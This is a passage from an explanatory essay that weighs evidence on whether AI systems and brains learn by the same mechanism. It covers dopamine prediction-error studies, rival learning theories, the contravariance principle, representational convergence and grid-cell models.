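*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) points out that recordings cannot show that dopamine causes learning. The neurons might only reflect an error that another part of the brain computes and uses. To test this, researchers put light-sensitive proteins into dopamine neurons and then switch the neurons on or off with a laser, a technique called optogenetics.

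Steinberg and colleagues used it in 2013 to repeat Kamin's blocking experiment with an artificial error. They stimulated the dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the new signal despite the older one. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, silencing the neurons mimicked the effect of a negative error.

These experiments are good evidence that dopamine can drive learning, but weaker evidence about what it represents. A larger reward also makes rats learn about a blocked signal, so the stimulation may have worked simply as extra reward. Mice will press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reports that some kept pressing even when they also got a foot shock. Dopamine may also affect behavior directly. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues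 (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that bursts of dopamine help to produce a learned response as well as to teach it. If so, an animal could behave differently during stimulation without having learned anything.

In the simplest temporal-difference account, a burst of dopamine adds value to whatever came before it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments that stimulated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events followed which. The rats connected the earlier signals with the particular events that came next, even when those events had no value to them, but the signals themselves gained no value.

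Dopamine neurons also respond to values that an animal has never experienced directly. Suppose a rat learns that a tone precedes a light, and later that the light precedes food. The tone has never come before food, but the rat can work out that it might. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rat dopamine neurons responded to signals of this kind. As in the salt experiment, a learner with only stored values could not respond this way. But temporal-difference errors can be calculated from inferred values as well as stored ones, so these findings count more against the simplest version of the theory than against the idea of prediction errors.

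### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In 2020 a newer idea from AI, distributional reinforcement learning, led to a more surprising match with the brain. Standard temporal-difference learning makes one prediction for each situation, the average reward to come. Distributional reinforcement learning makes many, some above the average and some below, which together describe the range of possible rewards. It can improve the performance of AI systems by a factor of two or more.

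The predictions spread out because the predictors differ in how much weight they give to good surprises relative to bad ones. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 7.5, because three times the good surprise of 2.5 balances the bad surprise of 7.5. One that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles at 2.5. If a reward of 5 then arrives, the optimistic predictor has an error of −2.5, the middle one has an error of 0 and the pessimistic one has an error of +2.5. In the standard version, all the predictors would be at 5 and none would have an error.

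Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in recordings that other researchers had made from mice. In one task, six mice received water in one of seven amounts, from 0.1 to 20 microliters, chosen at random. Of 40 dopamine neurons, 13 fired significantly above their usual rate after 5 microliters, and 10 fired significantly below it. Noise doesn't explain this difference, because when Dabney and colleagues split the trials at random into two halves, the amount at which a neuron switched from firing below its usual rate to firing above it in one half predicted the amount in the other half.

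In another task, five mice were given different smells that were followed by water 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Some neurons were optimistic, responding to the 50% smell almost as they did to the 90% smell. Others were pessimistic, responding to it almost as they did to the 10% smell. Of 31 neurons, ten were significantly optimistic and nine significantly pessimistic. Chance would have produced about three in total. Most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions, so the differences might have arisen because the mice expected water more on some days than on others. But a neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and both kinds of neuron appeared in the same animal.

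The most specific prediction was that the spread came from differences in how steeply neurons responded to good and bad surprises. Those that responded more steeply to good surprises should have been the optimistic ones, and they were. Some other models could also produce neurons that looked optimistic or pessimistic, but Dabney and colleagues found that the rest of the data contradicted those models. This match is much better evidence than a rising learning curve, because nobody designed the algorithm to fit these neurons, and without it there would have been little reason to expect optimism to go with a steeper response to good surprises. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex.

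Dabney and colleagues' evidence still comes from recordings. They suggested stimulating only the optimistic neurons, which ought to change what an animal expects, but they had not done this. Their analysis also assumes that dopamine carries some kind of reward prediction error, and another group challenged that assumption two years later.

### Learning backward from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed that animals learn what came before a reward and work out their predictions from that. In this account, when a mouse gets a reward, it looks back through its memory for a likely cause.

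Suppose a tone sounds 20 times an hour and is always followed by a drop of sugar water, but another 20 drops arrive without warning. Every tone is followed by a drop, but only half of the drops follow a tone. The algorithm, called ANCCR (short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), learns the backward probability, 0.5, that a tone came before a drop. It then uses Bayes's rule to get the forward probability that a drop will follow a tone, multiplying by the number of drops per tone to get 0.5 × 40/20 = 1. On this account, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning.

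The two theories predict nearly the same dopamine signals in most conditioning experiments. ANCCR also reproduces blocking and the effects of a reward's size and probability. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests in which the predictions differed. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest.

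In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at the start, when the drops are most unexpected, and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good.

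Some of the other tests used a tone that came three seconds before the sugar.

- When Jeong and colleagues permanently lengthened the wait from three seconds to nine, the response to the tone should have fallen, because a later reward is worth less, and there should have been a dip at three seconds. The mice learned the new timing, but neither change appeared.
- When the sugar stopped coming, the mice stopped licking. The dopamine response to the tone should have fallen to zero as well, but it stayed positive for long afterward. This fits the evidence from spontaneous recovery.
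- When one tone sometimes sounded again before the sugar from the last tone had arrived, the usual temporal-difference model treated the second tone as bad news, a sign that the sugar would be late. The response to it was weaker than usual but still positive.

In the only test that involved intervening on the neurons, mice received two signals in a row before the sugar. In temporal-difference learning, the earlier signal gains value through the prediction error at the later one. Jeong and colleagues silenced the dopamine neurons from the later signal until the reward. The temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would not learn and that dopamine would dip at the earlier signal, while ANCCR predicted slower learning. Every mouse learned and developed a positive response to the earlier signal.

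One of the eleven results conflicts with other work. As a temporal-difference learner improves, its error should shift gradually from the time of the reward back to the time of the signal. Jeong and colleagues did not see this shift, but Amo and colleagues reported it in the same year.

The larger difficulty is that a temporal-difference model needs a list of states, and nobody can observe which situations a mouse's brain treats as different. Models can differ, for example, on whether the wait between trials is a state. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every such list. They claim only that the algorithm fails under the usual assumptions, and they object that if researchers can choose the states freely, no experiment can show that the theory is wrong.

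### The reply about uncued rewards

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice a smell or other cue followed by a reward, and then added extra rewards. For some mice, the extra rewards came without warning, and this weakened both the licking and the dopamine response to the original cue. For others, a different cue came before each extra reward, and the extra rewards had no effect on either response.

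ANCCR has trouble explaining this result. In both groups, a smaller share of the rewards now followed the original cue, so a mouse that learned only by looking back should have responded less to that cue in both. A temporal-difference learner can treat the groups differently if the wait between trials counts as a state. Suppose the cue at first raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. If uncued rewards raise the expectation during the wait to 0.4, the cue adds only 0.6. When the extra rewards have their own cue, the mouse has less reason to expect a reward during the wait, so the original cue keeps more of its effect. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the study, concluded that the results reaffirmed the temporal-difference account against recent challenges.

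*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by arguing that mice may come to treat two cues as equivalent when both lead to the same reward. If so, every reward in the cued condition would still follow an equivalent cue, which would protect the original association. Uncued rewards would weaken the association because no cue came before them.

Each theory now needs an extra assumption about how mice divide up their experience. The temporal-difference theory must assume that mice treat the wait between trials as a state, and ANCCR must assume that they treat two cues as one. Neither assumption is far-fetched, and researchers should be able to test the second by varying how similar the cues are. Until there is independent evidence for one of them, the result with uncued rewards favors the temporal-difference theory only moderately.

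Dopamine ramps illustrate the same problem. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the standard reward prediction error should be zero. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, a temporal-difference model can produce ramps if value rises increasingly steeply near the goal. ANCCR can produce them too. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that ramps appear only when trials follow one another quickly.

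### The time between rewards

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that is harder to explain. The researchers trained thirsty mice with a quarter-second tone followed by sugar water, varied only the wait between trials, and counted how many trials passed before each mouse began to lick in response to the tone.

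| Wait between trials | Trials to learn | Trials × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For waits between trials of 30 seconds to 10 minutes, mice that waited ten times as long learned about ten times as much from each trial. They therefore needed about a tenth as many trials, and the total time to learn hardly changed. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with a one-minute wait and 3.6 with a ten-minute wait. The rule broke down at a one-hour wait, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials.

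Mice with longer waits also had fewer trials per day, but this does not explain why they learned more per trial. Mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had 50, even though they too might have been less full or had more nights to consolidate what they had learned. Extra tones during a ten-minute wait did not slow learning either. Burke and colleagues then rewarded only half of the tones in one group to test whether the time between tones or between rewards mattered. These mice needed about 45 rewards to learn, roughly half as many as mice that got sugar after every tone, so the time between rewards mattered rather than the time between tones.

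This rule follows naturally from ANCCR, which updates at each reward and weighs it against a longer stretch of the past when rewards are rare. In temporal-difference learning, the modeler picks the learning rate, which has no built-in link to the time between rewards. The best temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tried did not reproduce the rule. When they added the rule by hand, the model fitted the licking nearly as well as ANCCR did, but it still got the size of the final dopamine response wrong. They call the addition ad hoc, which seems fair, but since a temporal-difference model can include the rule, the rule does not exclude prediction errors.

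The mice that got sugar after half of the tones provided a more direct test. In the standard theory, a positive response to the tone means that the animal expects sugar, so there should be a dip whenever the sugar doesn't come. The response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip emerged only after about 107. Schultz's monkeys had trained for days, and both theories predict a dip by then. The delay might fit a version of the temporal-difference theory in which animals first learn that the tone predicts a reward and later learn when the reward comes.

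In a third account, animals learn from how much information a signal carries about when rewards will come. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) reports that dopamine changed sharply at the start and end of a tone in mice that could earn rewards only when the tone was off. Burke and colleagues object that existing theories of this kind predict that animals will need no fewer rewards to learn when only half of the tones are followed by a reward.

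Whichever account is right, waiting between examples affects how mice learn but not how most AI systems do. A standard training program changes a network's weights by the same amount whether the last example came a second ago or a week ago. An engineer could make the learning rate depend on elapsed time, but the usual learning rules don't require it.

Dopamine almost certainly plays a part in learning from reward, and in many conditions its signals look like temporal-difference errors. Dudhabhate and Costa call this one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also stress that dopamine neurons differ, and that the signals of those projecting to some regions do not look like prediction errors at all. It is less certain that the brain computes the temporal-difference error, since a different calculation can produce many of the same signals. The objection about rivers and highways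 applies here too, but in this case researchers have specified the rival mechanism and are testing it.

### How connections change

A reward prediction error measures how far the result differed from what the learner expected, but it doesn't show which connections were responsible. Dopamine spreads widely, so many connections receive much the same signal. In Schultz and colleagues' model, each connection changes in proportion to the error multiplied by its own activity. Backpropagation is more precise because it calculates a separate correction for every connection.

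Neuroscientists have usually thought this implausible in a brain, for three reasons.

- **Symmetric feedback.** In the network with two connections described earlier, backpropagation multiplied the correction for the first connection by the strength of the second, which was 2. Connections between nerve cells mostly carry signals one way, so a brain would need a return path that also had a strength of 2. When learning raised the forward connection to 2.05, the return path would have to follow.
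- **Separate phases.** A computer runs the network forward, stores the activity of every unit, and then runs the corrections backward. A brain keeps receiving new input and can't easily stop to do this.
- **Non-local errors.** The correction for an early connection depends on what happens many steps later. A real connection can respond to the two cells it joins and to chemicals around it, but it has no obvious access to the strengths of distant connections.

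The return path does not have to match the forward connection exactly. If its strength were 1 instead of 2, the correction for the first connection in the example would be 0.27 instead of 0.54, half the size but in the right direction. If it were −1, the initial corrections would go in the wrong direction. Even so, networks with fixed random feedback can often learn in simulations, because their forward connections gradually align with the feedback. Such feedback works less well in deep networks on hard tasks.

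Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues argued in 2020 that the brain might approximate backpropagation through differences in activity. Feedback would shift the activity of earlier cells toward what would have given a better result. Each connection would then change according to how much the feedback had shifted its own cell's activity, a difference that is available locally. In some versions, the feedback reaches a separate branch of the cell, called a dendrite, so the cell can keep the incoming signal apart from the correction without needing two phases.

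Error signals in the brain can vary from cell to cell, as Dabney and colleagues found when they recorded dopamine neurons. Those signals differed because they reflected more or less optimistic predictions of reward. Backpropagation needs each cell's correction to depend on that cell's own effect on the outcome, so that two cells with opposite effects get opposite corrections after the same mistake. The dopamine recordings are not evidence that the brain produces such corrections.

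### Prospective configuration

In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed a learning process called prospective configuration, which reverses the order of events in backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the connections first, and the activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the cells first settle into the activity that best fits both the input and the correct output, and the connections then change to make that activity more likely next time.

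Suppose that when a cat sees a cupboard open, a cell in its brain becomes active at a level of 1. This cell makes the cat expect both a rattle and a smell of food. All the connections have a strength of 1, so both expectations also have a level of 1. One day the cat smells food but hears no rattle.

Backpropagation traces the error about the rattle to two connections, the one from the cupboard to the cell and the one from the cell to the rattle. With a step size of 0.2, both weights fall to 0.8. The next time the cupboard opens, the cat expects the rattle at 0.64, which is an improvement. But it now expects the smell at only 0.80, although its earlier expectation of the smell was right.

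In prospective configuration, the cupboard first pushes the cell toward a level of 1, the silence toward 0 and the smell toward 1, and the cell settles at the best fit, their average of 0.67. At that level the cell would make the cat expect the smell too weakly, so its connection to the smell strengthens while the other two connections weaken. With a step size of 0.5, the cat next expects the rattle at 0.65, almost the same as before, but the smell at 0.93, so correcting the first expectation does much less damage to the second.

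This could help explain why new learning damages old skills less in people than in networks. Other mechanisms could also protect old learning, so it is not evidence that the brain works this way. But it does show that two networks with the same structure could correct their predictions of the rattle by nearly the same amount while using different learning rules. We could tell the networks apart by testing what they then predict about the smell.

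### From dopamine to language models

The commentary on Qian and colleagues' study describes temporal-difference learning as "a core algorithm that bridges neuroscience and artificial intelligence", but only some AI systems use it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, more precisely describes the temporal-difference error as a signal in one specific machine-learning algorithm. If dopamine carries this error, brains resemble the systems that learn from it, such as TD-Gammon and DeepMind's Atari programs. The resemblance is only between learning rules, because these programs change their weights by backpropagation and nobody has shown that brains do. Most of the recordings also come from mice, rats and monkeys, and Collins's results suggest that people often solve simple reward tasks in another way.

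The evidence doesn't automatically apply to language models. PPO with a critic is the closest match, since it can use the temporal-difference error directly. GRPO has no learned prediction of reward and no error that moves from the reward to an earlier signal. Even if Schultz and colleagues' theory were fully confirmed, it would not show that a model trained by GRPO learns as a monkey does.

Text prediction, which uses no reward, is closer to what psychologists call statistical learning, in which people and animals learn what tends to follow what without reward or instruction. Babies learn some of the structure of language this way. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Two engines of learning* (2026) says neuroscientists do not yet know whether prediction errors drive this kind of learning, and have not explored dopamine's role in it.

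## Can a shared task force two learners into the same mechanism?

A defender of the comparison between AI and human learning can reply that recognizing objects or holding a conversation is far harder than linking two towns. Many things can link two towns, so it is not surprising that a river and a highway both do. But if only a few mechanisms can recognize objects or hold a conversation, two systems that can both do one of these tasks probably use the same mechanism.

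The earlier odds calculation can show how much this reply might matter. It started from odds of 1 to 4 that two systems share a mechanism, and the shared outcome raised the probability only to 27%, because a different mechanism would have produced that outcome with probability 0.6. Now suppose the task is so hard that a different mechanism succeeds with probability 0.05. The same calculation gives

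1/4 × 0.9/0.05 = 9/2

which is a probability of about 82%.

Nobody has measured the figure of 0.05, though, and the result also depends on the starting probability. If the probability of a shared mechanism were 1% at the start, success at the task would raise it to only about 15%. The reply therefore needs evidence that hard tasks have few solutions, and some reason to think that engineers would find the brain's solution.

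### The contravariance principle

The philosopher Rosa Cao, who suggested the example of the two exam students, has developed this reply with the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they call it the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it, and the more likely any two of them are to be similar in the ways that matter for the task.

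Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. Sorting photographs into 1,000 kinds of object should be harder in this sense than telling two simple shapes apart on a gray background. By this definition, the harder task cannot have more solutions than the easier one, and they acknowledge that this part of the principle is a tautology.

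The tautology doesn't show that the remaining solutions are alike. Fewer things can fly across an ocean than across a field, but both geese and jets can do it. Cao and Yamins accept that a task may have several very different solutions, and say that only research can show how much a particular task limits them. They also warn that history can make a task look more constraining than it is. If an early ancestor happened to evolve one of several solutions and its descendants inherited it, we would find only that solution in nature. An artificial network trained on the task might learn a different one.

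Their main evidence comes from vision. Researchers trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, without using any brain data, and then recorded how the networks' units and neurons in monkeys' visual cortex responded to the same images. Weighted sums of the units' activity predicted the neurons' activity. Late layers of the network best predicted inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and middle layers best predicted V4, which supplies most of IT's input. Untrained networks predicted the neurons' activity less well.

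Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be a kind of miracle if the networks had nothing important in common with the brain. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Ronald Giere, the pattern of spots on X-ray photographs of DNA was good evidence for Watson and Crick's model because that pattern was likely if the model was right and very unlikely if it was badly wrong. The odds calculation with a probability of 0.05 uses the same reasoning.

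The match with monkey neurons is better evidence than performance on photographs alone, but it is not fully independent. The engineers who built the best networks wanted to win image-recognition contests and mostly knew little neuroscience, but Cao and Yamins note that these engineers may have used designs that others had based on neuroscience decades earlier. Some of the resemblance could come from borrowing, as it did with the law of effect. Borrowing a design cannot explain all of it, because training improved the predictions.

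It is also unclear how much we can learn about a network's design from how well it predicts brain activity. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict …* (2021) compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects. After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted activity in human IT cortex well. This could mean that the designs had converged on the brain's solution, or that the test was too easy to distinguish between them.

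### A proof for small networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle for certain artificial networks. They distinguish two ways corresponding layers of two networks can match. In weak alignment, a linear formula converts the activity of one layer into the activity of the other, but a unit in one network may correspond to a mixture of many units in the other. In strong alignment, each unit has its own counterpart with the same activity, except for a possible change of scale.

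Their first theorem shows that weak alignment can force strong alignment. Many networks use units that output 0 when their input is negative and pass the input on unchanged when it is positive, so the graph of each unit's output bends at 0. A linear formula can stretch, shift and mix graphs, but it cannot remove a bend that later layers use. If linear formulas relate two networks both before and after the units apply this rule, the bends must occur in the same places, so each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other.

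The guarantee covers only the units that the task needs. If a network needs at least *m* of the *d* units in a layer to solve the task, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's units must have counterparts. For a task that needs 80 units, that is at least 80% of a layer of 100 units, but only 8% of a layer of 1,000.

A second set of theorems shows that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no spare units, and their outputs match up to a linear transformation, then the networks must match unit by unit in every layer. For such networks, a shared outcome does establish a shared mechanism, at least in the trained networks.

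These conditions are strict. The theorems apply to networks with similar layered structures and the same type of unit, so they do not show that a brain must match a network made of different parts. Large AI networks usually have many more units than a task needs, and a brain region that serves many purposes may also have more than any one of them needs. Yamins and Nayebi also proved versions for approximate matches, but those still guarantee counterparts only for the units the task uses.

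### Convergence among AI systems

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI networks trained in different ways on different data are already coming to represent the world similarly, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. A representation is the pattern of activity that a network produces in response to an input. The name comes from Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

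Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training objective. For each pair of models, they listed the images that each model represented as most similar to a given image, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The lists overlapped more among models that could solve more tasks.

Huh and colleagues then gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 would be a complete match. With lists of ten nearest neighbors, two lists would share fewer than two items on average. That is still well above chance, since two random lists of ten drawn from 1,000 items would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects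 real differences between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, which is the contravariance principle again. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend to favor simple solutions, which may keep large ones from finding representations more complicated than necessary. A system built for one narrow purpose need not converge, since it may do better with a shortcut.

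Huh and colleagues also mention that networks could become more alike because AI researchers share design preferences, often try to imitate human abilities, and depend on the same kinds of hardware. This could happen even if the tasks allowed many other solutions.

Later work disagrees about what the similarity scores show. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this to mean that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which can arise more easily in larger models.

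*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend toward convergence in more capable models weakens as the test demands closer agreement. Similarly, rivers and roads matched in a coarse description but not in a more detailed one.

### Representations and learning rules

Most of this evidence is about what a system represents after training, but the claim that AI systems and people follow the same learning rule is about how they change. Two systems could arrive at the same representation in different ways. Suppose two programs each look for the straight line that best fits some points on a graph. One solves an equation in a single step. The other starts with a random line and adjusts it slightly thousands of times. Since only one line fits best, both programs finish with the same line.

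A task with only one solution provides poor evidence about how a system learned. If every successful learning rule leads to the same representation, we can't use that representation to identify which rule the learner used. Tighter task constraints strengthen the case for similar representations, but they also make those representations less informative about learning.

Cao and Yamins describe how a network is built in terms of its architecture, objective and learning rule. They take the counterpart of the learning rule in a living thing to be evolution and individual learning together. Even a perfect match between a trained network and an adult's visual cortex would not show that the adult had learned to see by anything like backpropagation, because evolution might have produced much of the cortex's organization.

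One could argue from the contravariance principle that few learning rules can train a large network to do anything difficult. Fixed random feedback, for instance, works less well than backpropagation in deep networks on hard tasks. But more than one rule can succeed even on them. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, GRPO trained language models to do mathematics about as well as one version of PPO did at large batch sizes, although only PPO used a learned prediction of reward. Both rely on backpropagation, so the result doesn't show how many alternatives to backpropagation exist.

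The probability of learning from reward without a shared mechanism is high, as Michie's matchboxes show. The figure of 0.05 would be more plausible for a demanding combination of abilities, such as learning quickly from few examples while keeping old skills. Current AI systems would have to show that combination before anyone could use it as evidence that they learn as people do.

### Testing the match in both directions

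Researchers usually test whether a network can predict brain activity. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also tested the opposite direction, using the activity of neurons in macaque IT cortex to predict the activity of units in networks trained to recognize objects.

The direction of prediction matters. Suppose a network has three unrelated units, A, B and C, and a brain has two neurons whose activities equal A + B and A − B. The network predicts both neurons perfectly. The neurons can predict A, which is half their sum, and B, which is half their difference, but they provide no information about C. The usual test, which predicts the neurons from the network, would give the network a perfect score even though a third of its units have no counterpart in the brain.

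*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), a conference abstract on the same work, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques that viewed 1,320 images. The researchers used 300 stylized images as a further test. Networks that did well on the usual test explained about 50% of the variation in the neurons' activity, but the neurons predicted many of the network units poorly. Muzellec and Kar call the units that the neurons could predict "common" and the others "unique".

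They did not find this asymmetry between two monkeys, whose neurons predicted each other about equally well. This comparison matters because 288 sites are a tiny sample of the cortex, and a unit that seems unique might have a counterpart among the unrecorded neurons. But each monkey's recordings were also only a sample, and this did not produce an asymmetry between the animals.

The number of predictors also matters. A network layer can contain thousands of units, which gives it an advantage over a few hundred recording sites, whereas two sets of monkey recordings are more evenly matched. To rule out this advantage as the explanation, researchers have to use similar numbers of units and recording sites as predictors.

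The unique units are a problem for a strong version of the convergence argument. These networks recognize objects well, but part of what they compute seems to have no counterpart in the recorded cortex. This is consistent with Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which don't cover units that the task doesn't need, so the theorems can't support the claim that the networks match the brain throughout.

### Grid cells

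Navigation provides a more direct test of the contravariance principle. Animals can keep track of their position from their own movements, an ability called path integration. In 2005, researchers described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex of rats. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that animals use these cells for path integration. In one experiment, researchers removed a type of receptor from part of the brain, which disrupted the grid cells but not other cells that respond to position. The animals became worse at path integration.

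Several groups reported that artificial networks develop grid cells when they learn path integration. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) report this as a main finding for networks whose units, like neurons, cannot have negative activity. If path integration alone produced such an unusual pattern, this would be a strong example of a task forcing two systems into the same solution.

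Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test this. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated room 2.2 meters square, and had to compute its position. Most networks met the researchers' standard for success, an average error below 10 centimeters, but few had even one unit with a pattern grid-like enough to count as a possible grid cell.

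Whether grids appeared depended on the form of the output the network had to produce. Neither networks that had to output coordinates nor those that had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells developed grids when each cell simply responded most strongly at one spot and less strongly farther away. Grids appeared when each simulated cell's response also had a dip around the central peak, and usually only when the peak had a suitable width. The dip favors patterns that repeat at a certain distance, so the training target already contained much of the structure of a grid.

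Real place cells do not show this dip, and including it did not improve path integration. The width of the peak also set the spacing of the grid. Rodents have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but almost all of the networks that formed grids had only one spacing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells varied widths and several peaks each, as real ones have, the networks still learned path integration but developed no grids.

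In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), including Yamins and Nayebi, replied that grid cells had appeared exactly where their earlier theory predicted. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that the training target, not path integration, produced the grids, and that this was their objection rather than fine-tuning. Simple networks trained on these targets could develop grids even without information about movement. They added that networks often failed to develop grids even under the conditions the theory specified.

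Dorrell and Whittington take a middle position. They don't consider it a fatal flaw that grids appear only with certain settings, since the brain might use those settings, but they consider the unrealistic place cells a serious problem. They conclude that later models explain grid cells better, because networks robustly develop grid cells when they have to integrate paths and encode position accurately under biological constraints, such as low, nonnegative firing rates.

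To develop grid cells with several spacings, a model also needs an objective that rewards it for separating positions it might confuse but gives no further reward for separating positions it already distinguishes well. Schaeffer and others used such an objective in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), and several spacings emerged.

So path integration alone does not force a network to use grid cells, but path integration combined with other constraints may. This supports a weaker form of the contravariance principle. The evidence would be stronger if the grid cells had been unexpected, but researchers already knew about them when they chose the constraints. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that networks trained on path integration would have led anyone to predict grid cells beforehand.

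Even networks that develop grid cells may not use them as animals do. In the leading model of the brain's mechanism, some cells respond both to position on the grid and to the direction of movement. They pass activity to the grid cells for the next position in that direction, and recordings suggest that the brain has such connections. In standard trained networks, units with striped activity patterns integrate paths instead, each tracking movement in one direction. These networks can integrate paths without their grid cells, whereas disrupting an animal's grid cells impairs its path integration. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that brains and these networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms.

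### From predicting the brain to working like it

Guest and Martin charge that researchers affirm the consequent when they infer that a network works like the brain because it predicts brain activity. The inference would be valid if every network that predicts brain activity worked like the brain. But researchers would need to establish this premise, and there are reasons to doubt it. For example, language models trained only on text can predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, which have no language.

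*A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) traces part of the problem to a change in what researchers want from neural networks. Before about 2010, researchers mainly used networks to explore the implications of their theories, and the psychologist James McClelland warned that a good fit to the data did not make a model the true explanation. Some researchers now treat prediction as the goal, and even define understanding as being able to predict all the explainable variation in the data.

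A researcher who only wants to predict brain activity can count a good prediction as success. But the researcher would commit the fallacy by citing that prediction as proof that the network has the brain's mechanism.

Cao and Yamins, who defend network models, had already answered a related charge, that the models merely fit curves to brain data. They said that researchers also need a fitting procedure to compare two animals' brains, and nobody concludes that those brains have nothing in common. Their no-miracles argument is about probability. It assumes only that a network with a very different mechanism would be unlikely to predict the brain so well, not that every network that predicts the brain works like it.

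Other defenders make a weaker claim. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* describes philosophers and scientists who regard networks as "runnable abstractions" or "minimal models". On these views, a network can explain part of how the visual system works if it shares some of that system's structure and organization, even if many details differ.

The no-miracles argument is weaker when the prediction is easier to make. Schaeffer and colleagues describe networks that predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity in other mice did, even though such networks had few grid cells and needed unrealistic place cells to develop them. They suggest that some networks predict well because their units have more varied activity, which gives the fitting procedure more patterns to combine. In their preliminary data, networks with more varied activity predicted better, and two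 other groups found similar relationships in macaque vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the correlation is not yet strong evidence.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that variety alone would not explain why early, middle and late layers match early, middle and late brain areas, respectively. This is a good reason to think vision networks and visual cortex share some of their organization. But they also describe a stricter goal for the field, a model whose behavior and internal representations differ from an animal's no more than one animal's differ from another's.

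The fallacy does not affect arguments from a failed prediction. If the networks that Muzellec and Kar tested met this stricter standard, a monkey's neurons should predict the networks' units about as well as they predict another monkey's neurons. The unique units are evidence that these networks do not yet meet it, provided that the number of predictors does not explain the difference in prediction. The common units may still correspond to something in the monkey's cortex. Researchers could test this by disabling those units and the matching neurons, then checking whether the network and the monkey make the same mistakes.

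## What evidence would establish a shared mechanism?

The comparison of a river and a highway shows that a shared outcome does not establish a shared mechanism, but it does not show what evidence would. Cognitive scientists and philosophers have long faced the same problem with computer models of the mind and have proposed several standards that require more than matching behavior. Since 2020, researchers have also developed ways to test for particular learning rules.

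### Weak and strong equivalence

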